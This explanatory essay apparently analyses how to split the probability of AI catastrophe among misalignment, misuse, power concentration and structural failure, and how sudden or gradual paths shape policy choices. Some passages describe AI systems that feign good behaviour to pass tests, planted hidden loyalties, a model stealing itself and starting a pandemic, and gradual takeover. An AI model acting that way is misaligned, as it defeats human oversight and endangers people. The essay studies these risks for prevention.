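This component has the weakest evidence of the four. Forethought's argument concerns AI systems far more advanced than those of 2025, and nobody has tested it with an experiment like the biology trial. The closest thing to data is evidence that few developers are in the lead. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a demanding test of scientific knowledge. Forethought also cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which would exclude most new competitors.

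The Hugging Face incident is a small piece of evidence for the same point. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI had built for internal research and did not plan to release, so outsiders had no chance to examine it before the incident.

Researchers have also built "sleeper agents", models that hide a planted goal until they get a chance to act on it. This shows that a developer could plant a loyalty, but Forethought describes today's versions as basic and easy to discover. If an auditor found a hidden loyalty to an executive in a widely used model, this component would rise sharply. The misalignment component would hardly change, because the model would be doing what somebody wanted.

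### Structural failure

The idea of structural failure, a catastrophe that none of the actors involved intends, comes largely from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They thought the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse was incomplete because both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either a system behaving unexpectedly or a person abusing it. They proposed a third perspective, structure, which also considers the circumstances that made that step likely.

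Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is to imagine that one of the people involved had behaved differently. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have made the harm much less likely, the problem lies with the engineer or user. In a structural problem the risk stays about the same, because someone else in the same position would have faced the same pressures. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

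Technology can make war more likely even when it works as its designers intended. Some historians think that Europe's railways helped to cause the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. AI could similarly make nuclear war more likely. Countries deter one another by keeping some missiles and submarines hidden, so that they can strike back after an attack. If AI made these easier to find, a government that only wanted to defend itself might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve any AI systems.

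Competition can also make AI less safe. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a person. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They worried that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

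On a larger scale, the chain would begin when any company or country that is cautious falls behind in a race. Each one drops precautions, or gives more decisions to AI, because its rivals are doing the same. Eventually a crisis develops too fast for people to manage, or people lose their influence little by little, a slower process called gradual disempowerment. By then, anyone who stepped back alone would lose to those who didn't.

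Making one company more careful won't fix this, so the remedy has to change everyone's incentives at once. Within a country, legislatures and courts can do that with regulation and liability. No such authority exists between countries, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to agreements such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Amodei's call for AI companies to coordinate on pace is a remedy of the same kind.

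In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a commitment that had tested whether one company could hold back alone. It had adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for dealing with catastrophic risks, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version bound the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) described the new version as keeping what had worked and adding measures for transparency and accountability.

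The executive's explanation fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test well. By this account, if Anthropic had kept its promise and paused, its competitors would have carried on and the world would have been about as dangerous as before. Outsiders have reason to be a little sceptical, because any company that wants to continue can point to its rivals. Whatever the motive, the promise lasted less than two and a half years, and Anthropic had presented itself as one of the more cautious developers. People who had counted on voluntary promises to hold back a race should raise their estimate of structural failure.

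The other components could move a little too. The pledge was to pause when protections were inadequate, so if competition leads Anthropic to release a model it cannot control, the resulting catastrophe might look like misalignment. Grey and Segerie treat race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", which makes every kind of catastrophe more likely, instead of as a separate cause. Anyone adding up the components has to decide where to count such cases.

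### Cases with more than one cause

These causes often overlap. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit neatly into one category, and they expect most real cases to combine categories. Anyone who divides an overall probability of catastrophe among causes therefore needs a rule that counts each catastrophe only once.

Assigning a catastrophe to whatever cause it could not have happened without leads to double counting when it needed two causes. Suppose someone gives a 2% chance to a scenario in which thieves steal a misaligned model and the model goes on to cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe required both the theft and the misalignment, so this rule would count the 2% under both misuse and misalignment.

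Assigning each case to its earliest cause avoids the double counting but puts too many cases under structural failure, because competition contributes to almost every decision to build or release AI. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* makes the related point that the category has vague boundaries if structural risk means any risk in which structural causes are especially important.

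A better rule looks at the moment when recovery becomes impossible and applies three questions in order:

1. Are AI systems causing the catastrophe by pursuing aims that none of the people who built or control them intended? If so, it counts as misalignment.
2. If not, does some person or group intend the outcome? If they want lasting control over everyone else, it counts as power concentration. If they want mass harm, it counts as misuse.
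3. If nobody intends the outcome, it counts as structural failure.

The order matters because a catastrophe that meets the first condition is not tested against the second. Each of the following cases would be hard to classify without this rule.

A model secretly loyal to an executive at the company that built it could be mistaken for a misaligned model, because most of its developers and all of its users would say they didn't intend its aims. But the executive who planted the loyalty did intend them, and the model does what that person wants. If the result is a permanent dictatorship, the catastrophe counts as power concentration. Alignment research would help little here, since it makes models better at following whoever trains them. Audits by people outside the executive's control would help much more.

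*A stolen model that then acts on its own.* Thieves take a model to commit crimes with it. They remove its safeguards, then lose control of it. If the model pursues aims that neither they nor its developers wanted, and humanity never recovers, the case counts as misalignment. If the model instead obeys the thieves throughout and kills as many people as they want, the case counts as misuse. Better security against theft would prevent both.

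Forethought describes a similar case in which plotters stage a coup using AI systems that only pretend to share their aims. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems take power for themselves. Although this began as an attempt to concentrate power, it counts as misalignment because the AI systems are in charge by the time recovery is impossible.

*A war started by automated systems.* Two countries let automated systems respond to attacks because human commanders are too slow, and a false alarm sets off an exchange that escalates until civilisation collapses. Each system follows its instructions and neither government wants the war, so it counts as structural failure. Competitive pressure leads countries into this position. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who thought his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained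 an advantage from their speed.

Small changes to the story can change which cause it falls under. If one of the systems had started the war to serve an aim of its own, the cause would be misalignment. If a leader had started it to conquer the world and succeeded, the cause would be power concentration. If he had wanted conquest and got mutual destruction, the cause would again be structural failure, because nobody would have intended the outcome.

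Negligence is also hard to classify. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* understands it to argue that much of the risk, perhaps most, comes from events that are negligent but unintended, and so fall somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the word "accident" doesn't excuse anybody, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The three questions avoid this dispute because they concern intended outcomes rather than blame. If a company suspects that its model has the wrong aims and releases it anyway, a resulting takeover counts as misalignment, however reckless the company was.

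Ordinary malfunctions, in which a system fails without having a wrong aim, fit the rule least well. They fall under structural failure by default, which is usually reasonable because one faulty system can cause a catastrophe only if a great many people depend on it or others react to its fault, as in the false alarm.

Because the rule is based on the moment when recovery becomes impossible, it repeats the focus on the end of the causal chain that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised. This does no harm when adding up probabilities, but it could mislead people who are choosing preventive measures, since the cheapest way to prevent a case that counts as misalignment might be better server security.

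### How other writers divide the risks

Researchers have published many other lists of causes, and Chin, who reviews more than a dozen, finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in a widely used overview, distinguish malicious use, the AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on safety has misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Bengio chairs, has risks from malicious use, from malfunctions and from systemic effects. Grey and Segerie use misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, with accidents and races as amplifiers. The categories correspond roughly as follows:

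| Cause | Hendrycks and colleagues | Google DeepMind | International AI Safety Report | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Rogue AIs | Misalignment | Malfunctions | Misalignment |
| Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse |
| Power concentration | No category of its own | No category of its own | No category of its own | Part of systemic risks |
| Structural failure | AI race | Structural risks | Systemic risks | Systemic risks |
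| Accidents without a wrong aim | Organisational risks | Mistakes | Malfunctions | Amplifier |

The lists agree most closely about misuse and less about accidents. Hendrycks et al. and Google DeepMind separate accidents from misalignment, whereas the International AI Safety Report puts both under malfunctions. An estimate of "malfunction risk" could therefore include everything from an unreliable medical chatbot to an AI takeover, so it would not be comparable with Carlsmith's figure.

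None of the four lists gives power concentration its own category, so writers who use them have to group it with other risks. Grey and Segerie define systemic risks as threats that no single actor intended, and they include the concentration of AI's capabilities in fewer hands. That describes a market that a few companies gradually come to dominate, but not Forethought's executive, who acts deliberately. Competition law might help with the market, while audits for hidden loyalties would help with the executive. A separate category keeps the deliberate seizure of power visible when someone divides a total probability of catastrophe among its causes.

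Chin suggests describing each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a category. The dimensions include whether anyone intends the harm, whether humans or AI systems cause it, and whether it involves one agent or several. A stolen model that acts on its own could then be described as partly intentional, which is more accurate than any single label. This method helps with finding safeguards, since each dimension suggests some of its own, but it is less useful for dividing a probability, because a single catastrophe has all seven dimensions and the shares would not add up to the total.

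### Updates that cancel out

Because the rule puts each catastrophe under exactly one cause, the four components add up:

P(doom) = P(misalignment) + P(misuse) + P(power concentration) + P(structural failure)

Unlike Christiano's overlapping endpoints, the components need no correction for double counting, as long as the same endpoint and deadline apply to all four.

New evidence can therefore change the components without changing their sum. In January 2026, someone might have put the total probability at 20%, with 8 points for misuse, 6 for misalignment, 3 for power concentration and 3 for structural failure. In February she reads the biology trial, decides that she had overestimated how much AI helps novices, and lowers misuse to 6. In August she reads OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident and raises misalignment to 8, which brings her total back to 20%.

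But her reasons for supporting one measure over another have changed. In January, a programme that halved the risk from misuse would have removed 4 points, and one that halved the risk from misalignment would have removed 3. By September, the first would remove 3 points and the second 4. If the two programmes cost the same and she can support only one, she should switch from the first to the second, even though her p(doom) has not changed.

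## Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Dividing the overall probability among the four causes still leaves out how fast the catastrophe would happen. An AI system might take control of the world within weeks, or people might lose control of the world over decades through changes that each looked harmless. People would have to prevent a sudden takeover in advance, but they might have time to notice and reverse a gradual loss of control. Two people can therefore agree on the total probability and the share from each cause, and still want different preparations.

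Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is that of an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

Kasirzadeh's main example of a decisive catastrophe is a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, about a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. The system acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more. It gets rid of people because they might switch it off, and nothing is strong enough to resist it. In an accumulative catastrophe, many ordinary AI systems each damage one part of society, the damage spreads to other parts, and society recovers a little less each time. Kasirzadeh compares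 this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm". By then AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life, and five problems have been building up:

- Personalised propaganda and faked videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people who have fallen for them once are easier to fool again.
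- Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Nobody can be sure that a document, or even a message from a friend, is genuine.
- Democracies have adopted the kind of mass surveillance once associated with dictatorships, so people censor themselves and trust their governments less.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one.
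- Constant data collection has made breaches of privacy routine, and automated profiling subjects some people to unjust scrutiny.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, crash. Protests and riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of each other to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes because conditions are changing so quickly. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

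This collapse is fast once it starts, but Kasirzadeh still counts it as accumulative because the earlier damage explains why nobody can stop it. If markets were stable and people trusted their governments, the same blackout would cause a terrible few weeks but not a collapse.

The story is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh doesn't attach a probability to it. Its last step is the hardest to accept. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, so a local crisis can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread but poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies recovered.

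### Christiano's two endings

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) had already described a slow catastrophe, which he called "going out with a whimper", and a fast one, which he called "going out with a bang".

The gradual catastrophe, or "whimper", arises because machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants, because nobody can score the answer. In this scenario, as AI takes over more work, it pursues measurable goals at the expense of ones that are harder to measure. Police forces reduce complaints and reported crime, partly by hiding their failures. Companies make profits by manipulating their customers and the officials who regulate them.

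For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to reason about, so they have AI correct it too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, so well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano doubts that everyone will ever agree that things have gone badly wrong. Some countries may slow down, but they will fall behind the others economically and militarily.

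In Christiano's sudden scenario, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. As in Carlsmith's argument, they pass developers' tests by appearing to behave well, then do useful work for years. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. When a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack strikes, the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating, and failures spread from one system to the next. Christiano thinks people could also lose control without violence. For example, a military leader might issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

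The slow and sudden scenarios both assume that nobody has worked out how to make AI systems try to do what people intend. The same failure can therefore cause a slow catastrophe, a sudden one, or a slow one that ends suddenly. Christiano admits that any precise story of this kind is very unlikely to come true in detail. His argument depends instead on developers having trouble telling a helpful system from one that is waiting for a chance to seize power, and in 2019 he said he didn't know how often training would produce the second kind.

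### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems might do exactly what their owners ask and still leave humanity powerless. In their account, governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because no institution has ever been able to do without people.

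Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work too. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to provide what they want.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence helped bring about public education and wider political rights, because states needed skilled workers and motivated armies. They point to countries that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and if AI systems also did its policing, it would have less to fear from a revolt.

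Even culture depends on people. An ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them, but one spread by AI systems would not need living followers.

This can happen without anyone planning it, because competition pushes companies and governments to replace people just as it pushes them to drop precautions. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two results. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable and even richer than today but no longer influence the direction of the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford the basics.

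The oil states are the best evidence for this mechanism, but their rulers still need human soldiers and officials, so they show what happens when dependence on citizens weakens, not when it ends. The mechanism also has no set pace, and a "gradual" catastrophe could be over within twenty years. In 2024 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to human extinction. He put most of that probability in the 2030s, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

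### The case for a sudden end

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a single superintelligent system would be enough to kill everyone. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews their argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Companies are trying to build a system smarter than all of humanity together, nothing in physics forbids it, and AI that automates AI research could get them there quickly.
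2. Engineers don't design such a system line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers whose meaning nobody can read.
3. A system trained to succeed learns to pursue goals, and those goals needn't be the ones its developers had in mind. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and they ended up craving ice cream.
4. The system could think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself in minutes, so humanity would lose a conflict with it, much as cavalry from 1825 would lose to a modern army.
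5. Developers would get no second attempt. Any system weak enough to test safely differs from the first one that could kill everyone, so success with the weaker system doesn't guarantee success with the stronger one.

The book also tells a story about a system named Sable, which steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, the virus seems mild but causes cancers, and people turn to Sable for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this is only one of many ways a catastrophe could happen. The plague lasts for years, but the catastrophe still counts as sudden because a short chain of events, beginning with the theft, settles the outcome long before most of the deaths.

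Kraus accepts that the danger is real but finds the fifth step poorly supported. That step requires a sharp break between systems that are safe to study and systems that could defeat humanity. If abilities improve more smoothly, developers could use each generation to help make the next one safe. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, similarly argues that the book relies on AI jumping quickly from below human level to far above it and barely defends the idea. Kraus also thinks better security at AI companies and laboratories could have stopped Sable at several points in the story, where hardly anyone tests it before release or suspects AI when disaster strikes.

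In a passage quoted by the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody knows what the point of no return is or when it will come. That uncertainty supports caution, but it doesn't show that there is a sharp break at that point. How much weight to give a sudden catastrophe depends mostly on whether there is one, and a person's overall probability of catastrophe doesn't reveal their view on that.

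### Four causes at two speeds

Each of the four causes can lead to catastrophe suddenly or gradually. Misaligned AI could cause a gradual catastrophe, for example, and competition could cause a sudden one. Chin lists gradual loss of control as a separate type of risk, which is unintentional and involves many actors. That description fits Kulveit and colleagues' account, but a gradual catastrophe could also have other causes.

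| Cause | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | A superintelligent system escapes from its developer and takes over | Systems seeking influence spread through ministries and armies until leaders' orders have no effect |
| Misuse | A terrorist group uses AI to create and release a pathogen, and civilisation never recovers | Groups that want mass harm attack harvests, hospitals and power grids year after year until nobody can rebuild them |
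| Power concentration | A leader stages a coup with military robots that obey only him | A few company owners gain control of candidates, news and investment while elections continue |
| Structural failure | Automated defence systems turn a false alarm into nuclear war | Companies and governments replace people because their rivals do, until people have no influence left |

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a gradual form of power concentration in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, but biased AI systems from big technology companies help the parties choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best payments. A small group decides foreign policy and what to invest in, and people accept this because they are getting richer. The case counts as power concentration if that group wants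 lasting control, and as structural failure if everyone involved is only following commercial incentives.

Christiano's "whimper" scenario is also hard to classify. The harm looks like structural failure while AI systems faithfully pursue the measures people set for them, but it is misalignment once they pursue aims of their own. Christiano sees no clear line between the two.

Kasirzadeh's perfect storm scenario could belong in several rows, depending on why the attackers launched the cyberattack. It would be structural failure if they wanted a ransom, since nobody would have intended the collapse, and misuse if they wanted to destroy civilisation. In both cases it would be gradual.

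The speed of a catastrophe can change which remedy works, even when the cause is the same. Audits for hidden loyalties might prevent the coup but would do much less about Hadshar's oligarchs, because they don't need an army.

### Preparing for each

Measures against a sudden catastrophe have to be in place before it starts. Kasirzadeh says they would need to resemble the controls on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for developing it and joint emergency plans. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and want a treaty to track most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

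If prevention fails, containment limits what a dangerous system can do. Kraus suggests tighter protection of models against theft, better security at biological laboratories, and cheap AI monitors that read other systems' messages and memories for signs of plotting. The last resort is to switch the system off. Operators need to rehearse this, because an untested shutdown may fail in an emergency, for instance if copies are running elsewhere or a hospital can't work without the system.

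A gradual catastrophe has no single event to prevent. Chin expects much of the work to come after AI is developed, in managing how it enters society and making sure that people can still meet their needs. People must first notice the decline, and Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. She leaves open how to tell when the damage has become critical. Without a way to tell, an indicator could worsen for years before anyone responded.

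Institutions can also delegate work to AI in ways they can reverse. A tax office that hands its assessments to an AI system could keep enough trained staff to take the job back, and practise doing so.

Finally, governments can preserve people's role in the institutions that are supposed to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues discuss requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work in important sectors. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around rules that cost them more money, and countries that adopt such rules alone may fall behind. Handing out AI's profits wouldn't solve the problem either, because people who live on state payments have less influence over the state than people whose taxes pay for it, and the state has more influence over them.

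Each set of measures helps with the other danger, though unevenly. A treaty that stopped research on superintelligence would slow the replacement of workers by better systems, but companies could keep replacing them with existing ones. Monitors that look for plotting would find nothing in Kulveit and colleagues' story, because no AI system in it has to plot. A shutdown switch is no use while voters and shareholders are happy with the system. Shutdown drills help more, because the staff who keep a hospital running without AI for a day are the people who could run it that way permanently.

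Keeping delegation to AI reversible guards against gradual catastrophe, but it also helps against some sudden ones. An economy that can manage without an AI system can turn it off, which removes one of a misaligned system's best protections. Armies that still depend on human soldiers are harder for an AI system to take over. But none of this would stop an engineered pandemic, and quarterly wage statistics wouldn't warn anyone about a system that had just escaped.

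### Would people notice and correct it?

The main objection to gradual scenarios is that people respond when their lives get worse. Jedlička (2026) raises this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that speeds up the decline but leave out the feedback that would slow it.

Jedlička can point to many past cases of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also doubts that the decline would happen everywhere at once, because the United States, China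 and the European Union regulate AI differently. Even the expectation of powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to change how people develop it, which he calls a "social singularity".

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They argue that the usual means of correction, such as strikes and revolts, depend on people being needed. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Hadshar adds that the loss may never be obvious. She expects Americans to keep the vote but find that it no longer decides very much. She thinks people could fail to coordinate in time even though almost everyone would end up worse off.

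The historical record supports Jedlička's view that people will resist, but it is weaker evidence that they will win. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. All the corrections he cites also happened when employers and governments still needed most people, so they can't show what would happen once that need ended. Jedlička partly concedes this, warning against survivorship bias (judging the odds only from societies that survived) and noting that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order.

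The timing of resistance matters more than whether it occurs. A backlash while workers can still strike could work, and anyone who expects one has reason to lower their probability of gradual catastrophe. Early choices matter for the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom's 2002 remark that near-term decisions may determine whether humanity ends up on a path to catastrophe, even if the catastrophe itself takes a long time.

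### Waiting and taking the step

How fast a catastrophe unfolds is separate from when people are exposed to the risk of it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up for as long as a situation lasts, from step risk (also called transition risk), which comes with making a particular change. A large asteroid hitting the Earth is a state risk, because each additional year adds slightly to the total chance of an impact. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

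A state risk can end in a sudden catastrophe. As long as countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch, each year brings some chance of a war that would be over in hours. A transition risk can lead to a gradual catastrophe. A government might hand its administration to AI in a single reform, then discover over the next thirty years that it cannot reverse the change.

The distinction between sudden and gradual catastrophe matters most when deciding whether to pause AI development, because delay affects the two risks in opposite ways. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the probability of catastrophe at 20% and expect superintelligent AI in ten years.

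Ana worries about the years before superintelligent AI arrives. She thinks terrorists could use existing models to start a pandemic, or automated weapons could start a war, and she puts this risk at 2 percentage points a year. She expects superintelligent AI to be safe and to end these dangers.

Ben thinks waiting is harmless and the danger comes from switching on the first superintelligent system. If that happens on schedule, he puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. By his estimate, each year of delay lowers it by 1 percentage point because researchers have more time to prepare.

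Governments now consider delaying superintelligence by five years:

| | No delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 years × 2 points = 20% | 15 years × 2 points = 30% |
| Ben | 20% | 20 − (5 years × 1 point) = 15% |

Ana should oppose the delay and Ben should support it, although they gave the same figure and want the same thing.

Ana's yearly risks can simply be added because each 2 points is a share of the total probability as she sees it today. If she meant a 2% chance in each year that civilisation reaches, her totals would be about 18% and 26%, and she would still oppose the delay. Her conclusion depends more on what happens during the pause. If governments used it to tighten controls on existing models and cut her estimate of the yearly risk to 1 point from the start, the total over fifteen years would be 15%, and she would agree with Ben.

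Most people probably expect some of both risks. For them, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from the transition by more than the extra year of waiting adds. Carla, who also says 20%, gives 1 point to each of the ten years and 10 points to the transition, and she expects the transition risk to fall by 1 point for each year of delay. After a five-year delay, she would count 15 points for the waiting and 5 for the transition, so her total would still be 20%.

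## Why the same total can support opposite policies

In the delay example, Ana and Ben wanted opposite things because they expected the danger at different times. People can also disagree because they expect it from different causes, even when timing makes no difference. The argument has four premises:

1. A headline probability is the sum of its components, one for each cause.
2. A policy can change different components by different factors.
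3. People with equal totals can have different splits.
4. The choice between policies depends on the total that would remain under each one, and on what each one costs.

If these claims are true, two people can agree on the total probability of catastrophe, what every policy would do and how bad a catastrophe would be, and still rationally want opposite policies.

The components add up to the total because each catastrophe counts under exactly one cause, and a total of 20% can divide in many ways. Only the premise that policies change the components by different factors needs evidence. If every policy changed them all by the same factor, it wouldn't matter how the total divided.

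### The formula

A multiplier is the factor by which a policy changes a component. A multiplier of 0.5 halves the component, 2 doubles it, and 1 leaves it alone. The risk that remains under policy *a* is

R(a) = Σ p(i) × m(a,i)

where the sum runs over the causes *i*, p(i) is the component for that cause on the present course, and m(a,i) is the multiplier of policy *a* for that cause. If every multiplier is 1, the formula gives back the headline probability.

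Someone who already expects a treaty has included part of its benefit in their 20% estimate for the present course, so multiplying that 20% by the treaty's full effect would count that part twice. The examples below avoid this by assuming that nobody expects either policy unless people campaign for it.

The loss of wealth or freedom a policy causes can be measured in percentage points of risk. If someone would accept up to 3 more points of risk to avoid that loss, it counts as 3 points. They should choose the policy with the lowest sum of remaining risk and loss.

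The expert study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* offers some evidence that real multipliers are unequal. Dividing the experts' estimate of each risk with pragmatic efforts to reduce it by their estimate under business as usual gives a rough multiplier:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic efforts | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% | 0.42 |
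| Misalignment | 17% | 9% | 0.53 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 0.57 |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 0.61 |

The researchers warn that their design can't explain the differences. Experts may think some risks are easier to reduce, work on some may already be under way, or the larger risks may have had further to fall. The last explanation doesn't fit competitive dynamics and power centralisation, which started at almost the same level and ended four points apart. One expert thought power centralisation was the hardest risk to reduce because the organisations that develop AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits.

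The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so different people produced different rows. They may also have imagined different measures, because the description was deliberately short. The threshold for a catastrophe was far lower than extinction or permanent disempowerment. The table is decent evidence that experts expect unequal effects, but its multipliers are not suitable for estimating p(doom).

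All four multipliers are below 1, so on these figures the efforts would reduce every component of the risk, but by different amounts. The argument is stronger when a policy lowers one component and raises another, as some real measures do.

### One supervised project or many open developers

Suppose a government is choosing between two ways of organising advanced AI. It could merge the leading companies into one supervised project and forbid anyone else to train the most capable models. Or it could encourage many open developers, who would publish their models' weights.

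Ann and Ben each put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. (This Ben doesn't share the views of the Ben who favoured delay.) Ann worries mostly about misaligned AI, while Ben worries mostly that a small group will use AI to seize power. They agree on the multipliers. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Cause | Ann | Ben | Supervised project | Open developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 14 | 2 | × 0.5 | × 1.25 |
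| Misuse | 2 | 4 | × 0.5 | × 1.5 |
| Power concentration | 2 | 10 | × 2 | × 0.4 |
| Structural failure | 2 | 4 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | | |

The multipliers have a rationale, though others could defend different ones. A single project has no domestic rival to beat, so it can spend longer on testing, and it can keep its models away from criminals. But whoever controls the project controls the best AI in the country. Open development gives more groups a chance to release a misaligned system, and anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. But it also makes it much harder for one group to have AI that nobody else can match. Ann and Ben think each policy's effects on structural failure cancel out. The project would end the race at home but might speed up the one abroad. Open developers would compete harder but wouldn't all depend on the same system.

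Putting the numbers into the formula gives:

- Ann, supervised project: 7 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 14%
- Ann, open developers: 17.5 + 3 + 0.8 + 2 = 23.3%
- Ben, supervised project: 1 + 2 + 20 + 4 = 27%
- Ben, open developers: 2.5 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 16.5%

Ann and Ben both put p(doom) at 20%, and neither has made a mistake, but Ann should support the project and Ben should support the open developers. Each thinks the other's choice is worse than doing nothing, because it would raise their own estimate above 20%.

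Subtracting one policy's risk from the other's shows what they are really disagreeing about. The project is safer whenever

0.75 × misalignment + 1 × misuse > 1.6 × power concentration

For Ann, the left side is 12.5 and the right side is 3.2. For Ben, the left side is 5.5 and the right side is 16. Structural failure is on neither side because neither policy changes it, so arguing about it would not bring Ann and Ben closer to agreeing on this choice.

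By the same inequality, Ann would be almost indifferent between the two policies if she shifted 4 points from misalignment to power concentration. Her components would then be 10, 2, 6 and 2, and she would put the risk at 20% under the project and 19.9% under the open developers. The discovery of a secretly loyal model could easily cause that shift, and her headline probability would still be 20%.

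Ann accepts twice the risk from power concentration to halve the risk from misalignment. Power concentration would then make up 4 of her remaining 14 points, or 29%, up from 10%. Someone who looked only at the new shares might think the policy had made the world more dangerous.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe how recovery rates can mislead in a similar way. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a civilisation-scale disaster from which humanity recovers and a 10% chance of one from which it never does. A measure then cuts the first chance by 15 percentage points and the second by 1. The chance of permanent loss falls from 10% to 9%, even though humanity's chance of recovering if a disaster happens also falls, from 67% to 36%. They conclude that people comparing interventions should look at the full risk that each one leaves.

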